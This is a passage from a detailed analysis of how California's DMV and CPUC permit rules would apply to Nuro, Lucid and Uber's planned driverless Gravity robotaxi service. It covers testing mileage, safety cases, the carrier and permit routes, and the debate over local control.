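The rules are much clearer for guests unconnected to the partners. A company with the right pilot permit can give them free rides without a deployment permit from either agency. The CPUC's treatment of journalists and investors shows that inviting a guest makes no legal difference.

Nuro can therefore already invite members of the public to ride in a Gravity with a safety driver. It could offer these rides to Uber's ordinary customers through the app, as long as it did not charge them and met the other conditions of the Drivered Pilot.

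To offer the same rides without a safety driver, it would need a Driverless Pilot permit. When Cruise became the first company to receive one, the CPUC announced that Cruise could carry the public in driverless test vehicles but could not charge for rides. Zoox has since offered free public rides under the same programme. The February 2025 version of Zoox's pilot permit (CPUC, 2025) requires a valid DMV testing permit for passenger trips, not a deployment permit.

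If Nuro obtains a Driverless Pilot permit, the partners could offer the public free driverless rides while they wait for permission to charge. The 2018 draft does not limit the number of free rides. But the partners could not carry passengers into San Francisco unless the DMV enlarged Nuro's testing area.

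## The DMV permit to operate outside testing

The Gravity can carry passengers for free under the DMV's testing programme, but Nuro needs a DMV deployment permit that covers the car before rides can be sold. Nuro already holds a deployment permit, which the DMV granted in 2020 for delivery vehicles. The regulations offer two ways to move a new vehicle out of testing, and which one applies depends on whether the 2020 permit counts. The longer route requires 50,000 test miles without a safety driver, while the shorter one requires 25,000 miles with or without a safety driver. Based on the wording of the rules, the shorter route seems more likely to apply, but Nuro has not announced which one it is following.

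### Where testing ends

The California DMV defines deployment as any use of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme it has authorised. The testing rules forbid Nuro to charge passengers, so a Gravity trip from Palo Alto to Mountain View is testing if the passenger rides free but deployment if the passenger pays, even if the software is the same.

The partners' business plan would go beyond testing even if they charged no fares. Uber or its fleet partners are due to own and operate the cars, but only Nuro and the people working for it may conduct the tests.

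In April 2026 the California DMV shortened its definition of deployment, deleting wording that mentioned operation by members of the public, sale, lease, and carrying people or goods for a fee. Paid rides are deployment under both versions. The new version could also cover a company that ran a free shuttle for years without testing anything, although the company could argue that every ride demonstrates the system, which is one of the purposes of testing.

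The DMV has also commented on who counts as a "designee", which may determine whether Uber's employees need the CPUC's protection. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed to define a designee as someone whom the manufacturer authorises to drive, operate or remotely support its vehicles. An Uber employee who only rides in the back seat doesn't fit that definition. However, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the finished rules, describes some passengers in test trucks as designees. Neither document binds the CPUC. The DMV lets anyone ride in a test car free of charge.

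A deployment permit can cover privately owned cars that still need a driver. Mercedes-Benz has one for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles per hour, in cars whose drivers must be ready to take over. In SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), a letter about the first formal draft of the rules, the city's transport planning agency found it unclear why a car that needs a driver would get a deployment permit. The reason is that a carmaker needs one before private customers can use such a system on public roads.

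By November 2026, only four companies had permission to deploy: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. The DMV adopted its first deployment rules in 2018, and California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) reported three companies with permission.

### What the application must contain

A company applying for its first deployment permit must certify that it has tested for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads. If the car can operate without a driver, the company must drive those miles under its driverless testing permit. Makers of heavy trucks may count some miles from other states, but makers of cars may not, so Nuro's tests in Houston would not count toward the total.

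The legal blog Inside Global Tech adds these miles to the 50,000 that a company must first drive with a safety driver, and concludes that a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 miles before driverless commercial service. That total is right for a new applicant, but Nuro already has permission to test the Gravity without a driver, so it has at most the second 50,000 miles left to drive.

The miles must extend "throughout the intended operational design domain". If Nuro wanted to sell rides at night, in light rain and on 45-mile-per-hour roads in two counties, it could not drive all its miles on sunny mornings in Mountain View. But the rule sets no minimum mileage for each road type or weather condition. As SFCTA pointed out, a company could name all of California as its domain and meet the mileage requirement by driving the length of the state and back 30 times.

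The company must also define the domain precisely. It must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside the domain, list the conditions the car cannot handle reliably, and explain what the car does when it meets one. It must give local authorities written notice of the roads, starting date and hours of the service, but the rule does not give them a veto.

Several other requirements are the same as for driverless testing, including the emergency telephone line, the communication link and the plan for police and firefighters. The company must certify that the car meets federal vehicle safety standards and obeys California traffic law, except where safety requires breaking a rule. It must update the software before any change in traffic law takes effect, and keep the car's maps current.

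Under the software rule, when someone other than the manufacturer owns an autonomous vehicle, the manufacturer must stop it from driving itself until the available safety and map updates are installed. Nuro would have to be able to take an Uber-owned Gravity out of service if the car had missed an update, even if Uber had customers waiting.

The application must also include an education plan for "end users" if the company's vehicles are for sale or lease to them. The DMV seems to have written this requirement for private motorists, since the plan must include extracts from the owner's manual. But Uber and its fleet partners would also count as end users if they owned the cars. Read literally, the rule requires Nuro to give them an agreement explaining what the driving system can and cannot do, which they must accept before first using the system.

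### The five parts of the safety case

The California DMV requires a description of the safety case and of the evidence in five areas. The safety case is supposed to explain why the car should behave safely on days not covered by its test miles.

Functional safety covers how a Gravity responds to faults, such as the failure of a computer or brake sensor. Safety of the intended function covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera could work as intended while the software mistook a person crouching beside a parked car for luggage. Artificial intelligence safety covers risks specific to machine learning, such as poor performance in situations missing from the training data. Cybersecurity covers attacks on the car and its supporting systems, including remote assistance. Operational safety covers how the company runs its fleet, such as how it maintains the cars and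 trains its staff.

The DMV found that no single technical standard covers automated driving, so it prescribes none for any of these areas and requires each company to say which standards and methods it used. Some required elements come from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. A company that considers an element irrelevant to its vehicle must justify leaving it out.

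The DMV loosened the requirement while drafting it. The first version required a completed safety case with evidence. Companies objected, and the final version instead requires a description of how the evidence supports the case. The DMV said it made the change because the full evidence can be long and highly technical, and because companies revise a safety case for as long as they develop the system.

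SFCTA accepted the idea of a safety case but doubted that the DMV could review one properly. Safety cases often run to hundreds of pages, and SFCTA thought the application fees were too low to pay for the necessary expertise. The fee for a deployment application is $3,275. SFCTA suggested checking each case against UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases, and hiring independent reviewers at the manufacturer's expense. The final rules allow the DMV to consult outside experts but do not require it to.

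The two sides also disagreed about updates. The draft would have required companies to send the DMV a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies complained that "material" was unclear, and the DMV dropped the requirement. SFCTA wanted the DMV to decide which changes were material and every company to resubmit its case at least once a year. Under the final rules, Nuro could change its software many times after approval without sending a new description, unless the DMV asked for one or Nuro applied for a further change to its permit. How much protection a safety case offers after approval therefore depends largely on how often the DMV asks for updates.

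### The operating record and the DMV's decision

With a first application for a Level 4 car, the company must submit four kinds of data from its tests:

- the total autonomous miles driven in the proposed operational design domain
- the crash reports it sent to the federal road safety regulator in the past year
- every hard-braking event in the past 12 months
- every immobilisation in the past 12 months

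SFCTA noticed that the draft version of this list covered a year's collisions but set no time limit for mileage, so it did not give a reliable way to compare companies by collisions per mile. The final text keeps that mismatch, but the DMV can now correct for it with the monthly mileage reports that testing companies must file. The mismatch would make little difference to the Gravity's record, because the car began driving itself on public roads only in December 2025. SFCTA also objected that the draft required the number of collisions but not their severity. Copies of the federal crash reports, which include injuries, largely solve that problem.

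The DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to ask for corrections. The DMV cannot approve a vehicle that needs no driver until 30 days after giving public notice of the application. If the DMV sends an application back as incomplete or in need of correction, the application expires a year after the company first submitted it.

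The DMV must approve the application if the paperwork is complete and the company's testing satisfies the agency that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of crashes, injuries or deaths. The decision depends mainly on the second condition, because the regulations don't define "unreasonable." In explaining a different part of the rules, the DMV linked the word to the standard that the federal regulator uses when it investigates vehicle defects, but this doesn't provide a numerical threshold.

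SFCTA proposed a more concrete test, in which the DMV would compare the risk with that of a sober, attentive human driving the same type of vehicle in the same conditions. The final regulations do not adopt this comparison or any other, so an applicant cannot calculate in advance whether its record is good enough, and an outsider cannot easily show that the DMV decided wrongly. A company that the DMV turns down has 60 days to request a hearing.

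Unlike a testing permit, which expires, a deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but can suspend it immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or if the vehicles are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. The DMV can also restrict the service in the same ways it can restrict a test programme.

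### Does Nuro's delivery permit count?

According to the California DMV's list of 5 November 2026, Nuro may deploy vehicles in the same two counties, at the same hours and in the same weather as it may test the driverless Gravity. Only the speed limit is lower, at 25 to 35 miles per hour. But Nuro cannot deploy the Gravity under the delivery permit until the DMV approves an amended application, which section 228.12 of the regulations requires for any new make or model.

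That section also provides the main argument that Nuro needs only an amendment. It lists seven changes that a permit holder can make by amendment, including adding a make or model "different than the vehicle(s) identified on the approved permit". Moving from an R2 delivery vehicle to a Lucid Gravity fits that description.

By definition, an original application comes from a manufacturer that has no valid deployment permit when it applies, and an amendment comes from one that already has a permit. Neither definition depends on whether the manufacturer has used a permit recently or what its vehicles carried. Since deployment permits do not expire, Nuro's permit would remain valid even if the company no longer made deliveries.

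The main argument for an original application is based on the purpose of the rules. In its April 2026 announcement, the California DMV described a sequence in which a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment, completing 50,000 miles "at each phase". A permit for small, slow delivery vehicles is little evidence that a large SUV can carry passengers safely. By amending its permit, Nuro could in principle qualify for paid driverless service using only supervised miles, which would defeat the purpose of the sequence.

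This is a good argument for a different rule, but the rule the DMV adopted gives it little support. The amendment list covers much larger changes than a new car, including new areas, new types of road, and even a different SAE level. Moving from a system that needs a human to one that doesn't therefore also counts as an amendment. The DMV plainly expected some amendments to be substantial. It kept the power to refuse them because they might involve "significant changes" to the vehicle technology or deployment strategy.

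In its 2025 letter, SFCTA asked the DMV for permit subtypes, including one for carrying passengers for hire and another for carrying ordinary goods. The adopted definitions instead contain a single deployment permit for both uses. With the subtypes, Nuro's delivery permit would probably not have covered carrying passengers.

The age of Nuro's permit does not appear to invalidate it. The new rules define a deployment permit by reference to a form dated December 2024, four years after Nuro received its permit, and they contain no transition clause for older permits. But if the date of the form mattered, any other company with a permit on an older form would also have lost its status in April 2026, and the DMV's list from November still shows Nuro as authorised to deploy. Without a transition clause, however, Nuro has no exemption from the new mileage minimums, which applied to new applications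 from the day the DMV adopted the rules.

In November 2025, the DMV amended Waymo's existing deployment permit to add a new vehicle, the Ojai, rather than requiring a new permit. This precedent applies less strongly to the Gravity, because Waymo was already carrying passengers under that permit and the earlier rules had no mileage minimum.

The closer precedent is Nuro's driverless testing permit, which also began as a permit for delivery vehicles. In spring 2026 the DMV added the Gravity to that permit and treated the change as a modification, even though the new car was larger and meant to carry people. It would be odd for the DMV to require a new application for the same change to Nuro's permit to operate outside testing.

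Industry groups seem to have understood the rules this way. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained in its *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, apparently from December 2025, that a change of make or model would trigger a requirement of 250,000 miles. That is the minimum for amending a heavy truck permit, a quarter of the 1 million test miles required for a first application. The group thought even this minimum too demanding, but it did not suggest that a new model would need an original application.

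The Gravity will probably need an amendment and 25,000 miles. The remaining doubt is mostly about how the DMV will apply the text. The agency can ask for any further information it considers necessary, and it must be satisfied that the risk is reasonable. It could accept Nuro's amendment form and still expect a substantial record of driving without safety drivers. Nuro began driverless testing in November 2026 although the amendment rule does not strictly require it, which suggests that Nuro expects to need such a record.

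### What the choice would change

| | Original application | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A company without a valid deployment permit | A company that already has one |
| Minimum miles for a driverless car | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Which miles count | Those under the driverless testing permit | Those under either testing permit |
| Safety case | Description of the case and its evidence | Description of an updated case, with data from road tests or simulation |
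| Crash, braking and immobilisation data | Required with the application | Only if the DMV asks |
| Public notice before approval | 30 days | 30 days |
| Fee | $3,275 | $3,275 |

The number of miles may matter less than where Nuro can drive them. Nuro's driverless testing permit does not cover San Francisco, so under the original route it would have to extend that permit and then test there without drivers before it could apply to sell rides in the city. Under the amendment route, miles with a safety driver count. Nuro can already drive those anywhere in the state, including San Francisco, and could use them to apply for the city directly.

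The same is true of freeways. The driverless Gravitys may not exceed 45 miles per hour, but cars with safety drivers may. One amendment could cover the new vehicle, San Francisco, freeways and a higher speed, as long as the test miles included all of them. A request for the two counties and 45 miles per hour would be a much smaller change to Nuro's current permit. The increase from 35 to 45 miles per hour would not require an amendment by itself, because only increases of more than 15 miles per hour do.

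The shorter route would also leave the public with less information about the decision. The documents listed for an amendment do not include crash, braking or immobilisation records. The DMV would still have these records, since Nuro must file them regularly as a testing company, but the amendment rule does not require the agency to assess them together.

As a deployment permit holder, Nuro must also report each quarter how far its vehicles have driven themselves, even if the distance is zero. Its first report was due on 30 September 2026, if the rules took effect on the day the DMV adopted them. That report would show whether Nuro still uses its delivery permit.

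### What 50,000 miles can and cannot prove

Both sides objected to the mileage minimums. SFCTA wrote that the minimums "do not offer even the barest assurance of public safety" and asked for at least 1 million miles at each stage. It noted that vehicles crossing the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge cover more than 50,000 miles in a three-hour morning peak, and that a fleet of 100 cars could reach the minimum in 20 days.

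A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose human drivers injure someone about once every million miles, roughly the American average. An equally safe robotaxi fleet would have a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 61% chance. An injury-free record over that distance therefore does very little to distinguish the two fleets. Over the 25,000 miles for an amendment, the more dangerous fleet's chance rises to 78%.

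SFCTA's million miles would be much better for detecting very dangerous systems. The fleet that is ten times as dangerous as human drivers would almost certainly injure someone over that distance. But a fleet twice as dangerous would still have about a one in seven chance of injuring no one, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a one in three chance. Fatal crashes are far rarer than injuries, so even a million miles would provide almost no evidence about the risk of death.

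SFCTA cited the Cruise robotaxi that struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco as evidence that serious defects can remain after millions of test miles. If so, its proposed minimum of 1 million miles would not have been enough to find the Cruise defect.

James Kaen, a member of the public, made the opposite complaint to the DMV. He argued that the permit process would delay a technology that could make transport cheaper, and asked for lower minimums for companies with good safety records. The DMV replied that it had set the minimums using its experience in California and industry data, to ensure "a sufficient evidence base" before driverless operation or deployment. It did not say in that reply which data it had used or how they led to 50,000 miles. An earlier draft, the California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback*, gave the figure only as "X number of miles".

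The DMV's minimum is easier to defend if it is only meant to supply material for the rest of the review. Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose common faults, though not to measure how often rare events happen. A fault that leaves a car stuck in traffic once every 5,000 miles would appear about ten times over that distance, and the company would have to report each case. The reviewers could then check whether the safety case had anticipated the fault and whether the company had fixed it.

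The DMV took the same view when other members of the public proposed a fixed penalty system, in which three accidents would lead to a public hearing. It rejected this as too rigid and said it preferred to judge the whole system, using the safety case, the incident reports and its power to restrict or suspend permits. This approach lets the agency act on one alarming incident without waiting for a third, but nobody outside the agency can tell beforehand how much risk it will accept.

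SFCTA also concluded from the low minimums that serious events will become frequent enough to measure only after deployment, when the cars are already carrying paying passengers. It therefore asked the DMV to collect mileage from commercial fleets too, which the draft rules had not required. The final rules require it in the quarterly reports. If the Gravity enters paid service, those reports and the accompanying crash reports will provide the first statistically useful evidence of its safety in California.

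## The CPUC permit for paid driverless rides and who must hold it

Even with DMV approval to deploy the Gravity, Uber cannot sell driverless rides in it until the CPUC authorises a carrier under its Driverless Deployment programme. The CPUC's five commissioners vote on each company's first application. The carrier will almost certainly have to be Nuro, even though Uber will take the bookings and Uber or its fleet partners are due to own the cars. Because the CPUC requires a carrier to own or lease its vehicles, Nuro would probably have to lease the Gravitys from their owners.

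### Fares with and without a safety driver

The commissioners created both programmes for paid rides on 19 November 2020, when they adopted the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (Decision 20-11-046). According to the CPUC's revised draft for that meeting, seven companies had received Drivered Pilot permits and had reported more than 600,000 autonomous miles. No company had a Driverless Pilot permit, so the CPUC wrote its rules for paid driverless rides before anyone had carried the public in its free driverless programme.

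Cruise, Waymo and Zoox argued that the pilots had already produced enough data. Waymo added that the reasons for allowing fares were the same with or without a safety driver. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance replied that fares would encourage companies to put large fleets on the road before anyone understood their effects. Transport agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco thought a testing period should serve safety and other public goals rather than revenue. The CPUC allowed fares in both programmes, but only for companies with a DMV deployment permit.

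The CPUC's Drivered Deployment programme covers paid rides with a safety driver. It does not require a Passenger Safety Plan or an advice letter, and a company can convert a Drivered Pilot permit, which Nuro has. If the DMV approved the Gravity for deployment before the commissioners approved driverless rides, Uber could perhaps sell rides with a safety driver in the meantime. Those rides would bring in some income and test the payment system, but they would not be the launch the partners have announced.

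Carriers in the pilot and deployment programmes send the CPUC quarterly reports. Under the 2020 draft, these cover where trips begin and end, how many accessible rides are available, and how well the service reaches disadvantaged communities. They also give separate mileage for driving while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger on board. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* later expanded the reporting rules for both programmes.

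### What a carrier needs before it applies

The basic requirement is a charter-party carrier permit, which Nuro already has and must renew every three years. The holder must maintain its vehicles, train its drivers, test them for drugs and alcohol, and carry liability and workers' compensation insurance. The permit alone does not authorise an autonomous service. Tesla carries Californians under an ordinary charter-party permit, and Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said in March that the company "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

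The DMV deployment permit comes next. The CPUC treats it as proof that the company has met the DMV's safety requirements and does not repeat that assessment.

Nuro might use its 2020 delivery permit to apply to the CPUC before the DMV approves the Gravity. This might save some time, but the CPUC could easily reject the application as premature. A first application must include a statement and map of the operational design domain on the DMV permit, and Nuro's permit does not yet allow it to deploy the Gravity anywhere. Waymo waited for the DMV's approval before it asked the CPUC to approve its new vehicle, the Ojai.

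The carrier must also insure its autonomous vehicles. The CPUC expects new entrants to the deployment programmes to certify 30 days of operation on California roads, as it does for companies in the pilots. Vehicles in a deployment programme need commercial registration. The CPUC has let pilot companies use cars with manufacturer plates, which are meant for testing and demonstration, but any Gravity with such plates would need new ones before carrying a paying passenger.

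### The Passenger Safety Plan, item by item

Unlike the Driverless Pilot, Driverless Deployment cannot start until the CPUC has approved the company's Passenger Safety Plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists eight things the plan must cover.

| The plan must describe how the carrier will | What this could involve for a Gravity booked through Uber |
|---|---|
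| Minimise the risks of riding without a driver | Helping a passenger who falls ill or is stranded |
| Minimise the risks of shared driverless rides, including assault and harassment | Required only if Uber wants to sell shared rides |
| Respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, such as hostile people | Deciding what remote staff do when someone blocks the car or refuses to get out |
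| Teach passengers about the technology, the ride and the safety procedures | Instructions in Uber's app and inside the car |
| Ensure that customers can identify, enter and leave the right car safely | Replacing the driver who would normally confirm a name or pull forward to a safer spot |
| Let passengers contact the service during a ride and get a timely, complete response | Deciding whether Nuro or Uber answers, and when one passes the call to the other |
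| Collect, answer and keep comments and complaints | Passing complaints made in Uber's app to the carrier |
| Make these measures work for all passengers, including those with disabilities | Giving a blind passenger a way to find the car |

Waymo's latest plan shows how much detail the CPUC sees. A Waymo passenger can make the car honk to help find it, change the pickup or drop-off point, and use an on-screen prompt to signal that they urgently need help. If a trip is interrupted, support staff can arrange another car.

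CPUC staff still asked Waymo for more detail on how it would stop children from riding alone and protect riders during major service disruptions. Waymo described age requirements at sign-up, detection inside the vehicle, enforcement of its terms of service, and teams that handle large incidents. Nuro can expect similar questions, and its answers would partly depend on Uber, which controls the customer accounts.

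The list contains no numerical standards. For example, it requires a carrier to ensure a "timely" response but sets no maximum waiting time. This lets each company design its own service, but it also makes a plan's completeness easier to check than its effectiveness.

### The Tier 3 letter and the commissioners' vote

A company applies for Driverless Deployment by sending a Tier 3 advice letter, which is a formal request, to the director of the CPUC's Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division. Anyone may protest or respond within 20 days, and the company may reply. Staff then draft a resolution and publish it for comment, and the commissioners vote on it.

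Staff often "suspend" an advice letter to get more time for their review. The suspension does not affect any permission the carrier already has, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The CPUC took about seven months to approve Cruise's first application and about eight to approve Waymo's.

The CPUC accepts protests only on certain grounds. An opponent can argue that:

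- the company did not give proper notice
- the request would break the law or a CPUC order, or has no basis in either
- the letter contains material errors or omissions
- the CPUC is already considering the same request in a formal proceeding
- the matter needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter
- the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, provided the argument would not reopen an earlier CPUC decision.

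Policy objections are not valid grounds for a protest if existing rules allow what the company is asking for, so a protest that robotaxis would put Uber's human drivers out of work would probably not be valid. A protest that Nuro's plan left out passengers who use wheelchairs probably would be, as would one that Nuro neither owned nor leased its cars.

These grounds are narrow. In 2026, the CPUC's staff rejected a protest against Waymo's planned expansion by the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis. The transit system had argued that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade, and that local governments had no say in where robotaxis operated. The staff did not decide whether these concerns were justified. They said that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road and that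 the other two points were general policy matters to be raised in a rulemaking.

The protest may still have had some influence. The transit agency had cited a San Francisco power outage in December 2025 as an example of how Waymo's cars could cause disruption. Staff later asked Waymo about such disruptions but did not say that the protest was the reason.

The CPUC approved paid driverless service for Waymo and Cruise in August 2023, with Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma casting the only vote against it (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

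Later changes are simpler because staff can approve them without a vote. A carrier must send a Tier 2 advice letter if it wants to change its service in a way that would "materially affect the approaches" in its safety plan, or if the DMV enlarges its operating area. If Nuro started in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, it could add San Francisco later with a change to its DMV permit and a Tier 2 letter. The public could still protest, and opponents could ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision.

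### Why Nuro has to be the carrier

The Driverless Deployment rules require the carrier itself to hold the DMV deployment permit. Only a manufacturer can get that permit, and for the Gravity, that is Nuro. The CPUC likewise says that a manufacturer with its DMV permit must apply for a charter-party permit if it wants to carry passengers. Nuro also obtained the Drivered Pilot permit in its own name, which suggests that the partners read the rules this way.

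Lucid builds the Gravity, but its announced role does not make it a passenger carrier. Selling a car to a passenger carrier does not require a charter-party permit.

Uber cannot run the 35,000 driverless Gravitys under its existing authority for ordinary rides. California classes that business as a transportation network company (TNC), which uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars. A driverless Gravity has no driver and belongs to a fleet. When San Diego's taxi committee described Waymo as an "autonomous TNC service", the CPUC corrected it, saying that autonomous passenger service "is not classified as a TNC" but comes under the charter-party system.

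Uber could apply for a charter-party permit for the robotaxi service, but it would still lack the DMV permit. It might in theory qualify for one by installing Nuro's driving system in the cars itself, since the DMV's definition of a manufacturer includes installers. It would then have to apply to the DMV with its own test record and safety case, which would remove much of the reason to work with Nuro.

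It is less clear whether Uber also needs its own permit to sell Nuro's rides. State law defines a charter-party carrier as anyone "engaged in the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation". Uber is due to take the bookings and may well collect the fares, and Uber or its partners would own the cars. Uber's role seems to go beyond advertising someone else's service, particularly since the CPUC has read "compensation" to include free rides.

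But the autonomous vehicle rules place the duties on the carrier that holds the DMV permit. The deployment decision has a section on outside contractors, but none on booking platforms. The decision also considered whether autonomous services needed a new regulatory category, but the CPUC has continued to license them as charter-party carriers. On the whole, the rules suggest that Uber can sell rides on Nuro's behalf if Nuro is the licensed carrier. The CPUC has not had to rule on the question, because Cruise and Waymo, the only companies it has approved for paid driverless rides, sold them through their own apps.

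Alternatively, Uber could hold a charter-party permit and use Nuro as a "subcarrier". The ordinary charter-party rules recognise subcarriers, since they require a carrier to have a safety training programme that covers them. The company providing the driverless ride would still need the autonomous vehicle permits, so Uber's permit would be in addition to Nuro's.

If Nuro is the carrier, it will be responsible to the CPUC for work that Uber does. Suppose a frightened passenger asks for help in Uber's app and waits 20 minutes for a reply. Nuro would have promised a timely response in its safety plan, so the CPUC would ask Nuro to explain the delay. Nuro would need a contract that gave it access to the records of Uber's support staff and enough control over their work to keep that promise. The CPUC might also be able to inspect Uber's records directly, because state law lets it inspect companies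 that control a carrier or are affiliated with one. Uber's investment in Nuro and its role in the service would support applying that law to Uber, but might not be enough.

### Cars that belong to someone else

General Order 157-E, the CPUC's rulebook for charter-party carriers, requires each carrier to file a list of the vehicles it uses. A carrier can list only vehicles it owns or leases. If Uber or a fleet partner buys the Gravitys, Nuro would have to lease them from the owner to list them.

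The CPUC has granted exemptions for cars that belong to a carrier's parent company. Uber is an investor in Nuro, but the partners have announced nothing that makes it Nuro's parent. A fleet partner would be even further from qualifying. Nuro could ask for a new kind of exemption, but under the existing rules, exemptions for deployment programmes need the commissioners' approval.

A simpler option would be a lease, in which Uber or its fleet partner could own the cars and lease them to Nuro, which would list them and provide the rides. The CPUC's 2020 draft notes that its passenger rules do not cover rental or lease contracts for autonomous vehicles, so the lease itself should not need a permit. The partners have not said whether they plan to do this.

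The word "operate" in the partners' announcement could cause more difficulty. If it means Uber's fleet partners will charge, clean, park and repair the cars, they can do so as Nuro's contractors. If it means they will provide the passenger service themselves, the plan is hard to reconcile with the current rules, because none of them is on the DMV's list of companies with permission to deploy.

The general order normally restricts who may drive a carrier's vehicles, but the CPUC's 2020 decision lets a company obtain an exemption to use outside contractors as safety drivers for as long as it holds its deployment permit. This exemption would be useful in Drivered Deployment. Supplying the drivers does not make another company the carrier.

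The partners have not announced a Driverless Deployment application by Nuro, or a carrier application by Uber or a fleet contractor. An advice letter from Nuro would be easy to notice, because the public must have a chance to protest it.

### Where Rulemaking 25-08-013 stands

The CPUC opened Rulemaking 25-08-013 in August 2025 to revise its rules for autonomous passenger service. A judge held a prehearing conference in January 2026, and by 17 February the companies, local agencies and unions had finished commenting on the first group of issues. Commissioner Baker's proposed Track 1A decision addresses most of them.

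The proposal was still pending at the end of October, when KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the CPUC was in the process of adopting new rules. On 8 December, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the commissioners had voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports. The vote was most likely on Baker's proposal, since airport service is one of its main subjects.

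The commissioners may have changed the text before adopting it. According to Hale, they removed a requirement in Baker's draft that the CPUC itself approve airport rides, so a company with the right permit needs only the airport's agreement. Hale's article is a brief report on a small technology site, and it does not establish that the rest of the September draft passed unchanged.

The draft would leave the path to paid rides largely unchanged. A company would still need a charter-party permit, a DMV deployment permit, a Passenger Safety Plan and a vote on a Tier 3 letter. The draft does not mention booking platforms, so it would not settle Uber's position.

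Several smaller changes could affect Nuro. CPUC staff, rather than the commissioners, could approve exemptions for cars owned by a carrier's parent company, and these would last as long as the carrier kept its autonomous vehicle authorisation and the facts did not change. The exemptions would not cover cars owned by an investor or business partner, so a lease would still be needed.

A carrier in Driverless Deployment that wanted to add a new vehicle would have to send a Tier 2 letter with an updated safety plan, an updated passenger consent plan and proof that the DMV had approved the vehicle. This requirement would apply if the partners later added a second Lucid model. Companies in Drivered Deployment would have to publish their operating areas, as those in Driverless Deployment already do.

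The 2020 decision automatically suspends a carrier's deployment permit if the DMV suspends or revokes the carrier's DMV permit, but the rules do not clearly explain how to restore the deployment permit. The draft would let CPUC staff restore it once the DMV had reinstated the DMV permit and the carrier had shown that it had fixed the problem. Staff could refer difficult cases to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to have this power only for Drivered Pilot permits, and only when the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the CPUC.

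The rulemaking will continue after Track 1A. The CPUC has left the question of children travelling alone for a separate decision. CPUC staff have directed supporters of local control to the rulemaking, although Baker's draft gives cities no new power over robotaxis.

### Should cities have a veto?

A California city cannot block a robotaxi service from operating on its streets once the two state agencies have approved it. Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials protested against this outside the CPUC's meeting in San Francisco on 29 October 2026. In September, the San Diego City Council called for more safeguards, Trevellyan (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. The report followed several months of news stories about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

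The strongest case for local control is that a stalled robotaxi can delay fire engines and ambulances, which cities pay for. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had publicly reported 55 incidents involving robotaxis, most of them in the previous several months. Jeanine Nicholson, then the city's fire chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars were "not ready for prime time".

San Francisco also objects to how the CPUC makes its decisions. In a filing against Waymo's 2023 approval, published by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), the city complained that the CPUC had checked Waymo's application against minimum requirements without asking whether those requirements were still adequate. By then the CPUC had evidence that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses and entered active emergency scenes. According to the filing, the CPUC did not require Waymo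 to prevent or even report such incidents.

Supporters of local control also compare robotaxis with taxis, which local authorities license in San Diego and elsewhere. A robotaxi may compete for the same passengers without any local permit. The San Diego taxi committee argued that this would widen an advantage app-based services already have over taxis.

Before adopting its 2020 decision, the CPUC considered local authority and refused to give cities a veto. According to Waymo, whose account appears in the CPUC's 2026 approval, the agency wanted to avoid a patchwork of local regulations. San Francisco's two transport agencies asked for a rehearing of the decision in *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*. The CPUC modified the decision in May 2021 but kept the deployment programmes. Its later approval of Waymo's service has also survived a legal challenge.

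Different robotaxi rules in each city would be a problem in the area where Nuro may test without a driver. Santa Clara and San Mateo counties together contain 35 cities and towns, and a trip from Palo Alto to San Jose can pass through several in half an hour. If Mountain View refused to allow robotaxis, Nuro would have to send the car around it or stop serving trips between the cities on either side. A small city could therefore limit the transport available to residents of neighbouring cities.

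The CPUC also points out that the legislature made the DMV responsible for safety on the road. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine is therefore mainly a matter for the DMV, even with a paying passenger aboard. This is a reasonable account of legal authority, but it does not resolve San Francisco's complaint that neither agency was dealing with the problem in 2023.

The patchwork argument is also weaker against more limited local control. A city could receive trip data, recommend permit conditions or ask the state to restrict robotaxis around a hospital without being able to block the whole service. In the current rulemaking, San Francisco's county transport agency asked for advance notice of changes to operating areas, and service workers' unions wanted suspended companies to need local agencies' approval before returning.

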